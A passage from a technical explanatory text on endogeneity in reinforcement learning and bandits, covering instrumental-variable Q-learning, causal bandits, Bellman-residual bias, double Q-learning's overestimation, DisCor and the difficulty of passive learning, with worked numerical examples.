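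An instrument also gives no information about users whose item it doesn't change. Nine tenths of the switched displays go to casual users, because they usually see B. If the effect differed between the two groups, the estimate would mostly reflect the effect on casual users.

### Instruments in Q-learning

Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build the same correction into Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They write this value as φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a list of unknown weights and φ is a list of features. For the delivery platform, the features could be 1, s, a, sa, s² and a². After each step the algorithm computes the surprise

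δ = R + γ max φ(S′, a′)·θ − φ(S, A)·θ,

where γ is the discount factor, S′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The surprise is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the value that the algorithm had predicted. The algorithm then adjusts the weights by a small step α:

θ ← θ + α δ φ(S, A).

The weights stop drifting when the average of δφ(S, A) is zero. If the recorded reward is R = r + ε, this average contains the extra term E[εφ(S, A)]. The term is zero if the error ε is unrelated to every feature. Otherwise the weights settle where the rest of the average cancels this term, which is generally not at their true values.

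The corrected algorithm, IV-Q-learning, keeps a second set of weights, a matrix Γ that predicts the features from a list of instruments Z. This is the first regression of two-stage least squares, carried out a step at a time:

Γ ← Γ + α′(φ(S, A) − ΓZ)Zᵀ,

where α′ is another small step. The algorithm computes the surprise as before but changes the direction of the update from the actual features to the predicted ones:

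θ ← θ + α δ ΓZ.

The extra term is now ΓE[εZ], which is zero if the instruments are unrelated to the error. Least-squares temporal-difference learning uses similar algebra to correct for a different error, which comes from the next state's value.

A sequential problem adds a condition that a single regression doesn't have. Given the current state and action, the instrument must not affect the next state. A random customer discount that accompanied the larger bonuses would violate this condition if it brought in users the following month.

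The proof that IV-Q-learning converges also requires a discount factor not too close to one, unless the policy collecting the data is near the optimal one and the instruments are strong. Li and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, IV-AC, an instrumental-variable version of actor-critic. IV-AC improves the policy as it learns, so the data come to resemble what the optimal policy would produce.

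### The simulations

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a version of the delivery problem with 10,000 periods. The bonus A was the sum of A₁, which varied at random around a multiple of the number of users, and A₂, which was pure noise. The true reward was SA − A², and the recorded reward exceeded it by 0.8A₂² plus unrelated noise. The algorithm could observe A₁, which served as the instrument.

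With a discount factor of 0.85, nominal 95 per cent intervals for the best bonus contained the true value in 91 to 99 per cent of runs for both IV-Q-learning and IV-AC. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a data-collecting policy far from the optimal one, coverage fell to between 65 and 74 per cent for IV-Q-learning but stayed at about 95 per cent or above for IV-AC. A third method corrected the rewards with instruments, then used inverse propensity weighting to evaluate other policies. Its typical errors were larger than IV-AC's in every setting because the weights multiply over a sequence of actions.

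All three methods use instruments, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instruments helped. A short calculation suggests that this particular error does little lasting harm. On average, half the difference between a bonus A and the policy's usual bonus mS comes from A₂, so the expected error given S and A is 0.2(A − mS)² plus a constant. Unusually large and unusually small bonuses therefore look better in the record than they are, but bonuses slightly above the usual level don't look better than those slightly below it.

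For a platform that ignores later periods, the best rule is 0.5S. An ordinary regression on data from the rule 0.8S would recommend 0.425S. If the platform kept retraining on data from its latest rule, it would get 0.519S, then 0.495S, and would approach 0.5S without an instrument. In the delivery example that motivates the algorithms, however, the error is βA², which depends on the whole bonus and leads retraining away from the right answer.

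### Share buybacks

In their buyback study, Li and colleagues estimated that companies buy fewer of their own shares than they should. Their instrument comes from earlier work by Almeida, Fos and Kronlund. A company that expects to report earnings of $2.99 per share when analysts forecast $3.00 can buy back some shares, divide its earnings among fewer of them and report $3.00. Companies that would otherwise land just below the forecast therefore buy more shares than companies just above it. Whether a company would land a cent above or below is arguably luck, so the instrument is whether it would have narrowly missed the forecast without a buyback.

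The first condition has some support. In a simplified regression without the dynamics, the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments predict purchases, was 12.19, slightly above the customary minimum of 10.

The second condition is harder to accept for this outcome. Almeida and colleagues used the near miss to study how buybacks affect other company policies. Li and colleagues use it to explain how the share price moves in the five days around the earnings announcement, when investors learn whether the company met its forecast. If a company that would have missed its forecast buys back too few shares, it reports a miss, and its price may fall for that reason. The near miss then affects the price directly as well as through the amount bought.

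The instrument also has to identify three terms in the value function, namely the size of the purchase, its square and its product with earnings per share. The square is needed to locate an optimum. Squaring a yes-or-no instrument adds no information, so the study instead multiplies it by earnings per share and by the square of earnings per share. The estimated optimum therefore depends on how the effect of a near miss varies with a company's earnings, and the F-statistic from the simplified regression does not test whether that variation is strong enough.

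### Instruments for a bandit that selects its users

In bandits with two or more arms, choosing arms by user characteristics can invalidate an instrument that is valid for the whole population. Suppose a user's score is v = z + u, where z is the instrument, and z and u are independent and each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. A new item brings in αv minutes of viewing, but the recorded minutes contain an error equal to u. If the site shows the item to everyone except users with a score of −2, z and u are correlated among the users who see it. Those with z = +1 have an average u of 0, while those with z = −1 all have u = +1, since u = −1 would give them a score of −2.

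Two-stage least squares on the new item's displays then gives α − 1, while ordinary least squares gives α + ½, so the instrument makes the estimate worse.

Li and colleagues solve this problem in their work on self-fulfilling bias by estimating all arms jointly. In this example, the missing values of u belong to the users who saw the familiar item. Once the analyst subtracts that item's known reward from their records and includes them in the regression, the average error is zero at both values of z, and the estimate is α. This works because each user's error is the same whichever item they see.

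Joint estimation needs at least as many instruments as there are combinations of arm and user characteristic, so a site with three items and ten characteristics needs at least 30. Li and colleagues suggest constructing extra instruments from a few original ones, for example by recording whether an instrument exceeds a threshold. This requires the error to average zero at every value of the original instruments, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with them.

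The algorithm has three phases. In the first, it picks arms at random and runs two-stage least squares separately for each arm, which is safe because the choice of arm does not yet depend on the user. In the second, it always picks the arm that looks best under those estimates, which it does not update. In the third, it updates the joint estimate after every round and uses it to choose the next arm, with or without an exploration bonus.

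The algorithm has a second phase, in which it collects data without learning from them, because the third phase's two regressions depend on each other. The first regression relies on how the instruments relate to the characteristics of users who get each arm, which depends on which arms the algorithm picked. The algorithm picked those arms using earlier reward estimates, which in turn came from the first regression. A bad early estimate can lead to wrong choices, which distort the first regression and make later estimates worse.

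Keeping the reward estimates fixed during the second phase removes this circularity. The algorithm then follows a single rule that is already close to the best one, so it enters the third phase with a stable first regression. Li and colleagues prove that the first two phases need to last only in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of rounds. They also prove that regret then grows no faster than that logarithm, or than its square if the algorithm uses an exploration bonus. The proof requires the phases to be sufficiently long but doesn't specify how many rounds a company should use.

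### Choosing arms by their instruments

*Causal Bandits* (Zhang, Chen and Singh, 2022) considers a shop that recommends products whose sellers set the prices. Sellers may raise prices when they expect high demand, so prices are related to changes in demand that the shop cannot see. The paper's algorithm, ε-BanditIV, predicts each product's features from its instruments. With a small probability ε it picks a product at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest plausible reward given the predicted features.

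This way of choosing avoids the selection problem of the previous example. The algorithm uses the instruments but not the actual features, which partly reflect the error, so its choices don't make the instruments related to the error. However, a shop that knows a product's actual price may want to use it. Zhang and colleagues define regret relative to the best choice that could be predicted from the instruments alone, so their bound doesn't include what the shop loses by ignoring the price.

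The algorithm needs to make some choices at random. If the probability of a random choice in round t, ε, falls as √(log t / t), the estimates converge to the true values and regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm then makes roughly 7,000 random choices in the first million rounds.

In simulations with 50 products and 2,000 rounds, ε-BanditIV had lower regret and smaller estimation errors than Thompson sampling and OFUL, a standard algorithm that also picks the arm with the highest plausible reward but assumes exogenous inputs. The advantage grew as the endogeneity got stronger. Including random choices in ε-BanditIV made its estimates more accurate but increased its regret. In a separate check with 1,000 runs, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 94.4 per cent of the time with two instruments and 94.6 per cent with one.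 A similar algorithm, OFUL-IV, by Riccardo Della Vecchia and Debabrota Basu, combines OFUL with a version of two-stage least squares that updates as data arrive.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their algorithm to online advertising auctions, using public records from the Chinese bidding platform iPinYou. An advertiser wants to know how much revenue an advertisement adds, but whether it wins each auction depends on rivals' bids, which may rise when demand is high. After 2,000 auctions, the standard algorithms' estimation errors were about 2.7 times as large as those of the instrumental versions when endogeneity was mild, and more than three times as large when it was stronger.

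These ratios are weak evidence about real auctions, because the instrument was artificial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the intensity of political advertising could serve as a real instrument, since it crowds out commercial advertisements. But an election campaign might also change what people buy. An advertiser could create a safer instrument by adding a random amount to its own bids. The random amount would affect how often the advertiser wins but would be unrelated to demand.

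### Chance inside a deployed algorithm

Many systems already contain such randomness. The economists Yusuke Narita and Kohei Yata treat an algorithm's recommendations as an instrument for what people then do. The recommendation depends only on inputs the company can record, so among people with the same chance of receiving it, who receives it is random.

Suppose the video site highlights a documentary for randomly chosen users and wants to know whether watching it makes people return the next day. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not answer this, because people who watch documentaries may be more loyal anyway. If highlighting raises the share of users who watch from 10 to 30 per cent and the share who return from 44 to 46 per cent, the estimated effect of watching is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. If the site highlights the documentary more often for some users than for others, the analyst can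 record a 1 if the site highlighted it for that user and a 0 if not, subtract the user's probability of getting the highlight, and use the remainder as the instrument.

This extends inverse propensity weighting to cases where the algorithm controls only the recommendation. The additional assumption is that a highlight affects whether users return only by getting them to watch. This assumption fails if the documentary takes the place of another item that would have brought them back.

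Narita and Yata's method also covers algorithms that make no random draws. Such an algorithm usually has cutoffs, and people just above a cutoff resemble those just below it. Narita and Yata calculate how often the algorithm would have made a given recommendation to people with slightly different inputs. If it would have done so for some of them but not others, the actual recommendation is close to random. They used this method to study pandemic relief that the government had allocated to American hospitals by a formula with cutoffs.

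This source of variation shrinks as an algorithm learns, because its choice probabilities approach 0 or 1 and fewer people are near a cutoff where they could have received something else. The instrument is therefore strongest early on, when the estimates that guide the policy are still poor.

### When the action causes the error

So far the error and the action have been related because they share a cause, such as how keen a user is or how high demand is. On the delivery platform with gamed ratings, the bonus itself causes the error. Anything that changes the bonus also changes the error, so no instrument that works through the bonus can satisfy the second condition.

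Suppose the platform adds a small random amount Z to each bonus, so that A = θS + Z, and uses Z as the instrument. The average error is βA², so a small increase in the bonus raises it at the rate 2βA, twice the error per unit of bonus, βA. Two-stage least squares measures the effect of these small increases and converges on θ\* + 2βθ, which has twice the bias of the ordinary least squares estimate from the original bonuses, θ\* + βθ.

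On the busy platform, the error depends on the number of users, so random changes in the bonus are unrelated to the error. The table compares the two platforms when the true value is 0.25 and the current policy is correct. The assumed β is 0.125 on the busy platform and 0.3 on the one with gamed ratings.

| Source of the rating error | Ordinary least squares | Instrument: last period's users | Instrument: random change in the bonus |
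|---|---|---|---|
| Many users (βS²) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large bonuses (βA²) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

The table includes last period's number of users because Li and colleagues suggest using earlier states and actions as instruments when the shocks to the state are independent over time. Earlier user numbers predict today's bonus because today's number of users depends on them. But they also predict today's rating error, through the number of users in one case and through the bonus in the other. Using last period's number as an instrument leaves the same bias as using no instrument.

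The other instrument they use for the delivery problem is A₁, the first part of the bonus in their simulation. It is unrelated to the error only because they let the error depend on the second part alone. A real platform would need a similar division, such as riders pressing customers for ratings when their bonus depends on ratings but not when it depends on hours worked. Random changes in the hourly part would then be a valid instrument, provided that both parts affect service equally. The instrument would fail if the pressure on customers depended on the total bonus.

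When the action causes the error in the recorded reward, an instrument does no better than ordinary exploration. A random bonus is already independent of everything that happened before the platform set it, and an instrument that acts through the bonus cannot improve on that. Li and colleagues contrast instruments with exploration, which they say produces biased knowledge when the recorded rewards are biased, but for this kind of error the instrument has the same problem. If the platform retrains repeatedly with random changes as the instrument, its policy converges on 0.625, which maximizes the recorded reward but loses money. Retraining with ordinary least squares would stop at 0.357.

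The contrast does apply when a user characteristic is endogenous. Choosing arms at random doesn't remove the relationship between a visitor's age and consumer sentiment, so estimating the effect of age still requires an instrument.

### Weak instruments and tests

Even a valid instrument can be too weak to use. If its correlation with the input is ρ, two-stage least squares needs about 1/ρ² times as many observations as ordinary least squares for the same precision. In the simulated delivery problem, with a policy of 0.6S, about 52 per cent of any deviation in the number of users carries over to the next period. The correlation between today's number and the number five periods ago is then about 0.04, so using the older number as an instrument would take roughly 700 times the data. Older values may be safer if the error fades over time, but they are also weaker, so an analyst has to trade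 validity against strength. Adding many lagged values doesn't avoid the problem. With many weak instruments, the first regression starts to fit noise, and this pulls the estimate back towards the biased least-squares value.

The Hausman test compares the ordinary estimate with the instrumental one. If the input is exogenous and the instrument is valid, the two should agree apart from chance, so a large difference is evidence of endogeneity if the instrument is valid. An analyst who used last period's users as the instrument on either platform would find no difference and might conclude that there was no bias. If the analyst instead used random changes as the instrument on the platform with gamed ratings, a large enough sample would show that the two estimates, 0.325 and 0.40, differ. The analyst would correctly infer that the bonus is endogenous but would then adopt the instrumental estimate,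 which is the worse of the two.

If there are more instruments than endogenous inputs, an overidentification test can check whether they give the same estimate. On the busy platform, user numbers from one and two periods ago would both give 0.75, and the test would pass because both instruments have the same flaw. Last period's users and a random change in the bonus would give different estimates on both platforms. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which instrument to trust. The random change gives the right answer on the busy platform, but neither instrument does on the other. Valid instruments can also give different estimates if they affect different people and the true effect varies from person to person. The server example has only one instrument, so the test can't be used there.

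### Measuring the reward another way

A platform whose bonuses inflate its ratings needs a second measurement of customer satisfaction that the bonuses don't distort. It could hire an outside firm to phone a random sample of customers, without telling riders which ones. The answers can be noisy, and they can all be half a point too high, as long as their error doesn't depend on the bonus.

The sample can be much smaller than the main log, because the platform uses it only to learn how the gap between ratings and answers changes with the bonus. If the gap grows as βA², the platform can estimate β and subtract the estimated error from every recorded reward. If the true β is 0.3 and the platform estimates 0.25, an error of 0.05A² remains. Retraining with ordinary least squares then ends at a bonus of 0.25 / 0.95 = 0.263 instead of 0.357. A platform that also varied its bonuses at random and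 maximized the corrected reward would end at 0.278 instead of 0.625, and earn almost 99 per cent of the best possible reward.

Random variation in the bonuses also lets the platform use the phone calls to measure the gap at bonuses that a fixed rule would not produce. Under a fixed rule, it would have to guess how the gap changes at those bonuses. The platform needs to continue the calls after the policy changes, because larger bonuses may lead riders to find new ways of influencing ratings or to start influencing the survey.

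## Correlated errors in reinforcement learning's value estimates

A reinforcement-learning algorithm could draw wrong conclusions from a company's data even if the company measured every reward correctly and logged everything that influenced its choices. An action can affect rewards for months or years, and most algorithms don't wait to see them all. They record the next reward and use their own estimates for the later ones. Errors in those estimates can then become correlated with the regression's inputs or with the choice of action.

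The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from that state under a given policy. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits this sum into the next reward and the value of the next state, discounted by γ:

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′) | s].

For the value of an action under the best policy, which Q-learning estimates, the equation is

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(S′, a′) | s, a].

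Learning algorithms use the right-hand side as a target. Suppose the delivery platform earns 2 this month, estimates the value of next month's state at 50 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The target for this month's state is then 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the platform update its estimates every month, but any error in the 50 carries over into the 47.

### The next state on both sides

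A natural way to estimate the values is to minimize the average of (r + γV(s′) − V(s))², the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation in the data. The A-split example in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how this goes wrong. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability, without a reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but minimizing the squared errors gives 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4.

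| Squared error | True values (1/2, 1, 0) | Fitted values (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B or C | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Last step of the episode | 0 | 1/16 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The wrong values halve the total error, and more episodes would not change that. A learner that relied on them would take a guaranteed payment of 0.8 over a chance to start in B.

For any state, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of r + γV(s′). The true values make the first term zero. But the variance also depends on the values, and minimizing the average squared error reduces it by moving V(B) and V(C) closer together.

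Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, describe this as an endogenous regression. They rewrite the Bellman equation so that the recorded reward is the outcome:

r = [V(s) − γV(s′)] + γ[V(s′) − E(V(S′) | s)] + [r − E(R | s)].

The first bracket is what the model fits, and the other two make up the error term. The value of the next state appears in both the first bracket and the error term, with opposite signs. In a step from A to B, the first bracket is −1/2 and the error is +1/2. In a step from A to C, the signs are reversed. If the current state fully determined the next one, the second bracket would be zero and the bias would disappear.

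If a learner can return to the same state and draw a second, independent next state, it can remove the bias by multiplying the errors from the two draws instead of squaring one of them. From A, with the true values, each error is +1/2 or −1/2 independently of the other, so their product averages zero. In general, the expected product is the square of the average error, with no variance term, so the true values minimize it. A learner can get the second draw from a simulator by resetting it to the earlier state, but a delivery platform can't rerun a month.

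Even a second draw does not always help. Suppose there are two versions of A that look the same to the learner, one of which always leads to B and the other always to C. The second draw from either version then repeats the first, and the method again gives values of 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C.

### The current state as an instrument

In 1996 Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced least-squares temporal-difference learning, which needs only one next state. Like IV-Q-learning, it represents the value as features times unknown weights, here φ(s)·θ. The regression's inputs are then φ(s) − γφ(s′), and the error contains the unpredictable part of φ(s′).

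The features of the current state, φ(s), can serve as instruments. They are related to the inputs because they are part of them. They are unrelated to the error because the error is whatever the current state doesn't predict. With as many instruments as inputs, the instrumental-variable formula gives

θ̂ = [Σ φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ φ(s)r,

which is Bradtke and Barto's estimator. Chen and colleagues note that they derived it from two-stage least squares, but that later research largely ignored the connection.

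In the A-split example, suppose each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The formula then requires the errors to average zero over the visits to each state separately. The visits to B give V(B) = 1, those to C give V(C) = 0, and those to A give V(A) = 1/2, the average of the two. The method also finds the correct values for B and C when two versions of A look the same.

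Most instruments rest on an argument about how the world works, such as that a server affects clicks only through the item it shows. Here the argument comes from the definition of a Markov decision process, in which the past does not help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. The argument can still fail if the recorded reward contains an error that depends on the number of users, as on the busy delivery platform, because the features of the current state are then related to that error. IV-Q-learning, which Li and colleagues designed for such errors, therefore uses outside instruments. Chen and colleagues add that the condition holds only approximately when the features cannot represent the true values.

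Another solution is to hold the value of the next state fixed while estimating the value of the current one. Fitted Q evaluation does this in rounds, treating r + γV(s′) as the outcome and taking V(s′) from the previous round, so the next state no longer appears among the inputs. If all values start at zero, the first round on A-split gives 1 for B and 0 for A and C, and the second round raises A to 1/2. Each round carries the effect of a reward back only one step, so a reward 100 steps away takes about 100 rounds to affect the starting state's value.

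DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from screen images, uses a similar device. It computes its targets with a copy of its neural network, called the target network, which it updates only at intervals. Engineers adopted the target network to keep training stable. Chen and colleagues point out that it also removes the relationship between the inputs and the error.

### How much the instrument helps

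Chen and colleagues tested these methods on a chain of 100 states with rewards concentrated in the middle. The only action moves one state to the right with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. With 100,000 recorded steps, the instrumental method and fitted Q evaluation both reproduced the true values, while direct minimization of the squared errors was heavily biased. Direct minimization was accurate when the action always worked, but its bias grew quickly as the action became less reliable. The instrumental method lost its advantage when data were scarce or came mostly from the far end of the chain.

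They then turned to offline policy evaluation, estimating from a log how well some other policy would do. They used seven tasks, ranging from catching falling blocks to making a simulated humanoid run, each at six levels of randomness, for a total of 42 environments. They compared direct minimization, two versions of fitted Q evaluation and six instrumental methods that don't require values to be linear in fixed features. One of the six came from *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020), which showed that offline evaluation with neural networks is also an instrumental-variable problem.

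In the easier test, on three of the tasks, the policy that collected the data was the target policy with random actions 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. The most accurate method was a version of fitted Q evaluation that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards. The best instrumental method was adversarial GMM, which trains a second network to find functions of the current state and action that are still related to the error. It was about as good as ordinary fitted Q evaluation. Three of the other instrumental methods did badly. On two tasks, the error of direct minimization rose as the environment became more random.

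Chen and colleagues also checked whether the network's features or the correlation with the next state caused this error. They took the features that adversarial GMM had learned on the block-catching task and re-estimated only the last layer of weights. The estimates matched the true values when the current state was used as an instrument, but those from direct minimization with the same features were far off.

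The harder test used all seven tasks, with data from partly trained policies in a separate training run. No method was best on every task. Adversarial GMM was the most accurate on the humanoid, where both versions of fitted Q evaluation failed, but it did worse on several other tasks. Direct minimization was the most stable, though its median error was somewhat higher than that of the best methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that other errors outweighed its bias, because the data were limited and covered different situations from those the target policy would meet. Removing the correlation therefore matters most when the environment is random and the logged data resemble what the target policy would produce.

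### Choosing and scoring with the same estimates

Another problem with Q-learning is that its target uses the highest of several estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 unless both are −1, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998. The algorithm selects the action whose error is most favourable, then scores it using the estimate that contains that error. The analyst of the three-pull experiment who reported the better-looking arm made the same mistake.

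Bootstrapping passes this maximization bias on to earlier states. Suppose all true values are zero, and errors at every state put the maximum estimate 0.5 above the average. If the average estimate is u, the average target is γ(u + 0.5), where γ is the discount factor. The two are equal when u = 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and 49.5 for γ = 0.99. Q-learning with a separate entry for every state and action can average the errors away over time, but a neural network that keeps changing may not.

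If all values were too high by the same amount, the choice of action would not change, but uneven errors can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the video site can show a familiar item that brings in 5 minutes of viewing or open a page of ten new items that bring in 4.5 minutes each. If its estimates for the new items are off by a minute in either direction, the best one will appear to be worth about 5.5 minutes. The site will usually open the page and lose half a minute of viewing.

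The remedy, which van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed in 2010, is to choose with one set of estimates and score with another. In the example with two worthless actions, the second estimate of the chosen action is still +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0. The algorithm keeps two functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the coin picks Q₁, the update is

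Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γQ₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a)],

where α is a small step and a\* is the next action that Q₁ rates highest. Van Hasselt proved that the algorithm converges on the best policy and reported good results in some settings where overestimation made ordinary Q-learning perform very poorly.

The double method can underestimate the value of the best action. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same errors as before, the single estimate of the best value averages 1.25 and the double estimate averages 0.75, below the true value of 1. The double estimate averages 0.75 because errors lead to the worse action being selected a quarter of the time, so it matches the average value of the selected action rather than the value of the best one.

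### Two estimators with shared errors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN substantially overestimated values in some Atari games. It introduced Double DQN, which chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the target network. But the target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors.

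If the chooser's and scorer's errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, the bias is ρ times what it would be with a single estimate. When ρ is 0.9, the double method removes only a tenth of the bias. The same applies to any scorer that shares the chooser's errors, such as an evaluator built from the language model whose answers it grades.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN with a version that trains two value functions, each of which evaluates the actions the other selects. They ran both on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, and measured overestimation as the predicted value minus the rewards the agent then collected. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new version reduced overestimation in 42 games and learned faster or reached higher scores in 47.

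The experiments also varied how much of the network the two functions shared. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the results, measured relative to human play.

| What the two functions share | Score compared with Double DQN | Errors in the values |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | 31 per cent higher | Still mostly too high |
| The layers that process the image | 32 per cent higher | Lower, often too low |
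| Nothing | 23 per cent higher | Lowest, often too low |

The less the functions shared, the lower their estimates were, as expected from the argument about correlated errors, but the scores did not improve correspondingly. In a further test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues stored the data in two separate sets, one for each function. This brought the overestimation of the first version closer to zero but slightly lowered its scores. With fully separate networks, splitting the data this way lowered the scores substantially. Two functions that share nothing must each learn everything from half the data, which can hurt performance more than the reduction in bias helps it.

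The new version also updated its networks half as often, which alone could have slowed the growth of errors. To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its update rate on the same 11 games, and it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Slowing Double DQN's updates did not improve its scores.

### When new experience does not correct old values

Two value functions trained on separate data still learn from the actions of a single policy. In a bandit, a policy exposes overrated arms by choosing them. The video site, for example, kept showing an overrated item until its lower click rate appeared in the data. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

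Kumar and colleagues show that bootstrapping can prevent the correction. If the algorithm overrates an action because it overrates the state that follows, taking the action again produces another target with the same error. Only experience of what happens after that state can correct the estimate, and the algorithm may rarely collect such experience.

One example is a tree of seven states with two actions in each. Every episode starts at the top, passes through one of two middle states and ends in one of four bottom states, where the rewards are. A policy that chooses at random visits the top state in every episode but each bottom state in only a quarter of them. The bottom states, which have accurate targets, are therefore the rarest in the data. If the algorithm stored each value separately, it would eventually learn them all. But a neural network adjusts many values at once, so the frequent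 updates near the top, which rely on wrong targets, can undo what it learned about the bottom states. Q-learning failed to converge when it trained on the states its policy visited, but it quickly found the right values when it updated the bottom states first and moved up.

Kumar and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of rounds Q-learning needs when it learns from data its own policies produced. For a family of problems with 2^H states, that number is at least proportional to γ^(−H), where γ is the discount factor, even if the features can represent the right values almost perfectly. The bound grows exponentially with H, but its size in practice depends on γ. With H = 20, or about a million states, γ^(−H) is about a million when γ is 0.5 but only about 8 when γ is 0.9.

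Their experiments on small problems give more direct evidence. They gave the algorithm every possible transition, so it had nothing left to explore, and varied only the weight on each one. When transitions were weighted by how often the current policy visited them, the average error in the values fell quickly at first but then stayed well above zero, even though the network could represent the right values. When the weights came from the visits of all past policies, the algorithm got stuck less often, but its error sometimes jumped even after the policy was nearly optimal. For long periods, errors tended to increase most in the states the policy visited most. In a comparable bandit problem, by contrast, visits reduced the errors until the estimates had converged.

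Their algorithm, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. It trains a second network, Δ, to estimate how much error has accumulated in each value. The weight of a transition is proportional to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′) / τ),

where a′ is the next action and τ controls how sharply the weight falls. Unlike inverse propensity weights, these do not depend on how common a transition is, only on how far its target can be trusted.

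When a single policy had to learn ten robotic manipulation tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50 per cent higher than that of soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm on which it was built. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and soft actor-critic on three. The gain was small on easier tasks. DisCor's estimate of its own error also relies on bootstrapping, so it can be wrong too. A version that used the true errors did somewhat better in the small problems.

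Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), the researchers' own account of the work, mentions earlier experiments in which Q-learning seemed to do best with data spread evenly over all states and actions. A learner can rarely collect such data, because it must first find out how to reach every state.

### Learning from another agent's experience

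Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that cannot act on its own mistakes. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens saw the same things but only one controlled how they both moved, and only that kitten developed normal vision.

In the main experiment, two Double DQN agents with the same design but different random starting weights learned to play the same Atari game. The active agent chose the actions, and the passive agent trained on the same data in the same order but played only when the researchers tested it. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states, on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated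 some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

An example shows how identical data can produce such different results. Suppose the active agent has 18 actions and picks one at random 1 per cent of the time. Each action it doesn't prefer in a given state then appears about once in 1,800 visits to that state. If the active agent's network overrates one of these actions enough to prefer it, the agent starts taking it and discovers the mistake. If only the passive agent's network overrates it, the data rarely contain the action, so the mistake is rarely corrected, and the passive agent takes the action whenever it reaches that state in a test.

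Ostrovski and colleagues changed one part of the experiment at a time, mostly on four games.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent's disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Passive agent uses the active agent's targets | Slightly smaller |
| Active agent takes more random actions | Smaller |
| Passive agent has access to more old data | Somewhat smaller |
| Passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
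| Passive agent trains only the last layer and shares the rest | None left |
| 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data are its own | Much smaller |
| Half of the passive agent's data are its own | None left |

The first row suggests that bootstrapping was not the main cause. When trained on the active agent's targets, the passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the network causes the problem by estimating values wrongly where data is missing, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

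A second experiment supports this. A trained agent's policy was frozen, and an exact copy of the agent continued to learn from the data that the frozen policy produced. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed. This also happened when the copy learned from the total rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping or a maximum. Its predictions became accurate for the frozen policy's usual actions but were wrong for rare ones, sometimes too high, so a policy that picked the action with the highest prediction performed badly. The on-policy data were enough to evaluate the frozen policy but not to choose a better one.

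Kumar and colleagues found that a learner's own data can fail to correct its values, while Ostrovski and colleagues found that a learner does badly without its own data. These results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every transition and showed that it matters how the transitions are weighted. Ostrovski and colleagues withheld the transitions that the passive agent would have produced, which no weighting can restore. Taking an overrated action reveals what happens next, but if the value of the next state is also wrong, the learner has to correct that value before it can benefit.

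Both studies used algorithms that are now several years old, and the size of the effects may differ for newer ones. In the more recent experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates per step of play, and the scores of their two-function agents fell. They suggest that with fewer updates the network reuses each piece of data less often and the stored data come from fewer, more recent versions of the policy. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, too, extra updates on another agent's data made the passive agent worse.

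## Recommenders trained and tested on responses to their own recommendations

A recommender shows each user only a few items from its catalogue, so most of its training data are responses to its own earlier choices. Suppose the video site shows each user the items its model scores highest and retrains the model every night on the clicks. Endogeneity can enter at several points in this cycle.

### One retraining cycle

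The recommender's scores depend on earlier clicks, so its choice of items violates strict exogeneity and biases the items' average click rates, as in the three-pull experiment. If the scores also use a signal that the next model lacks, sequential exogeneity fails too.

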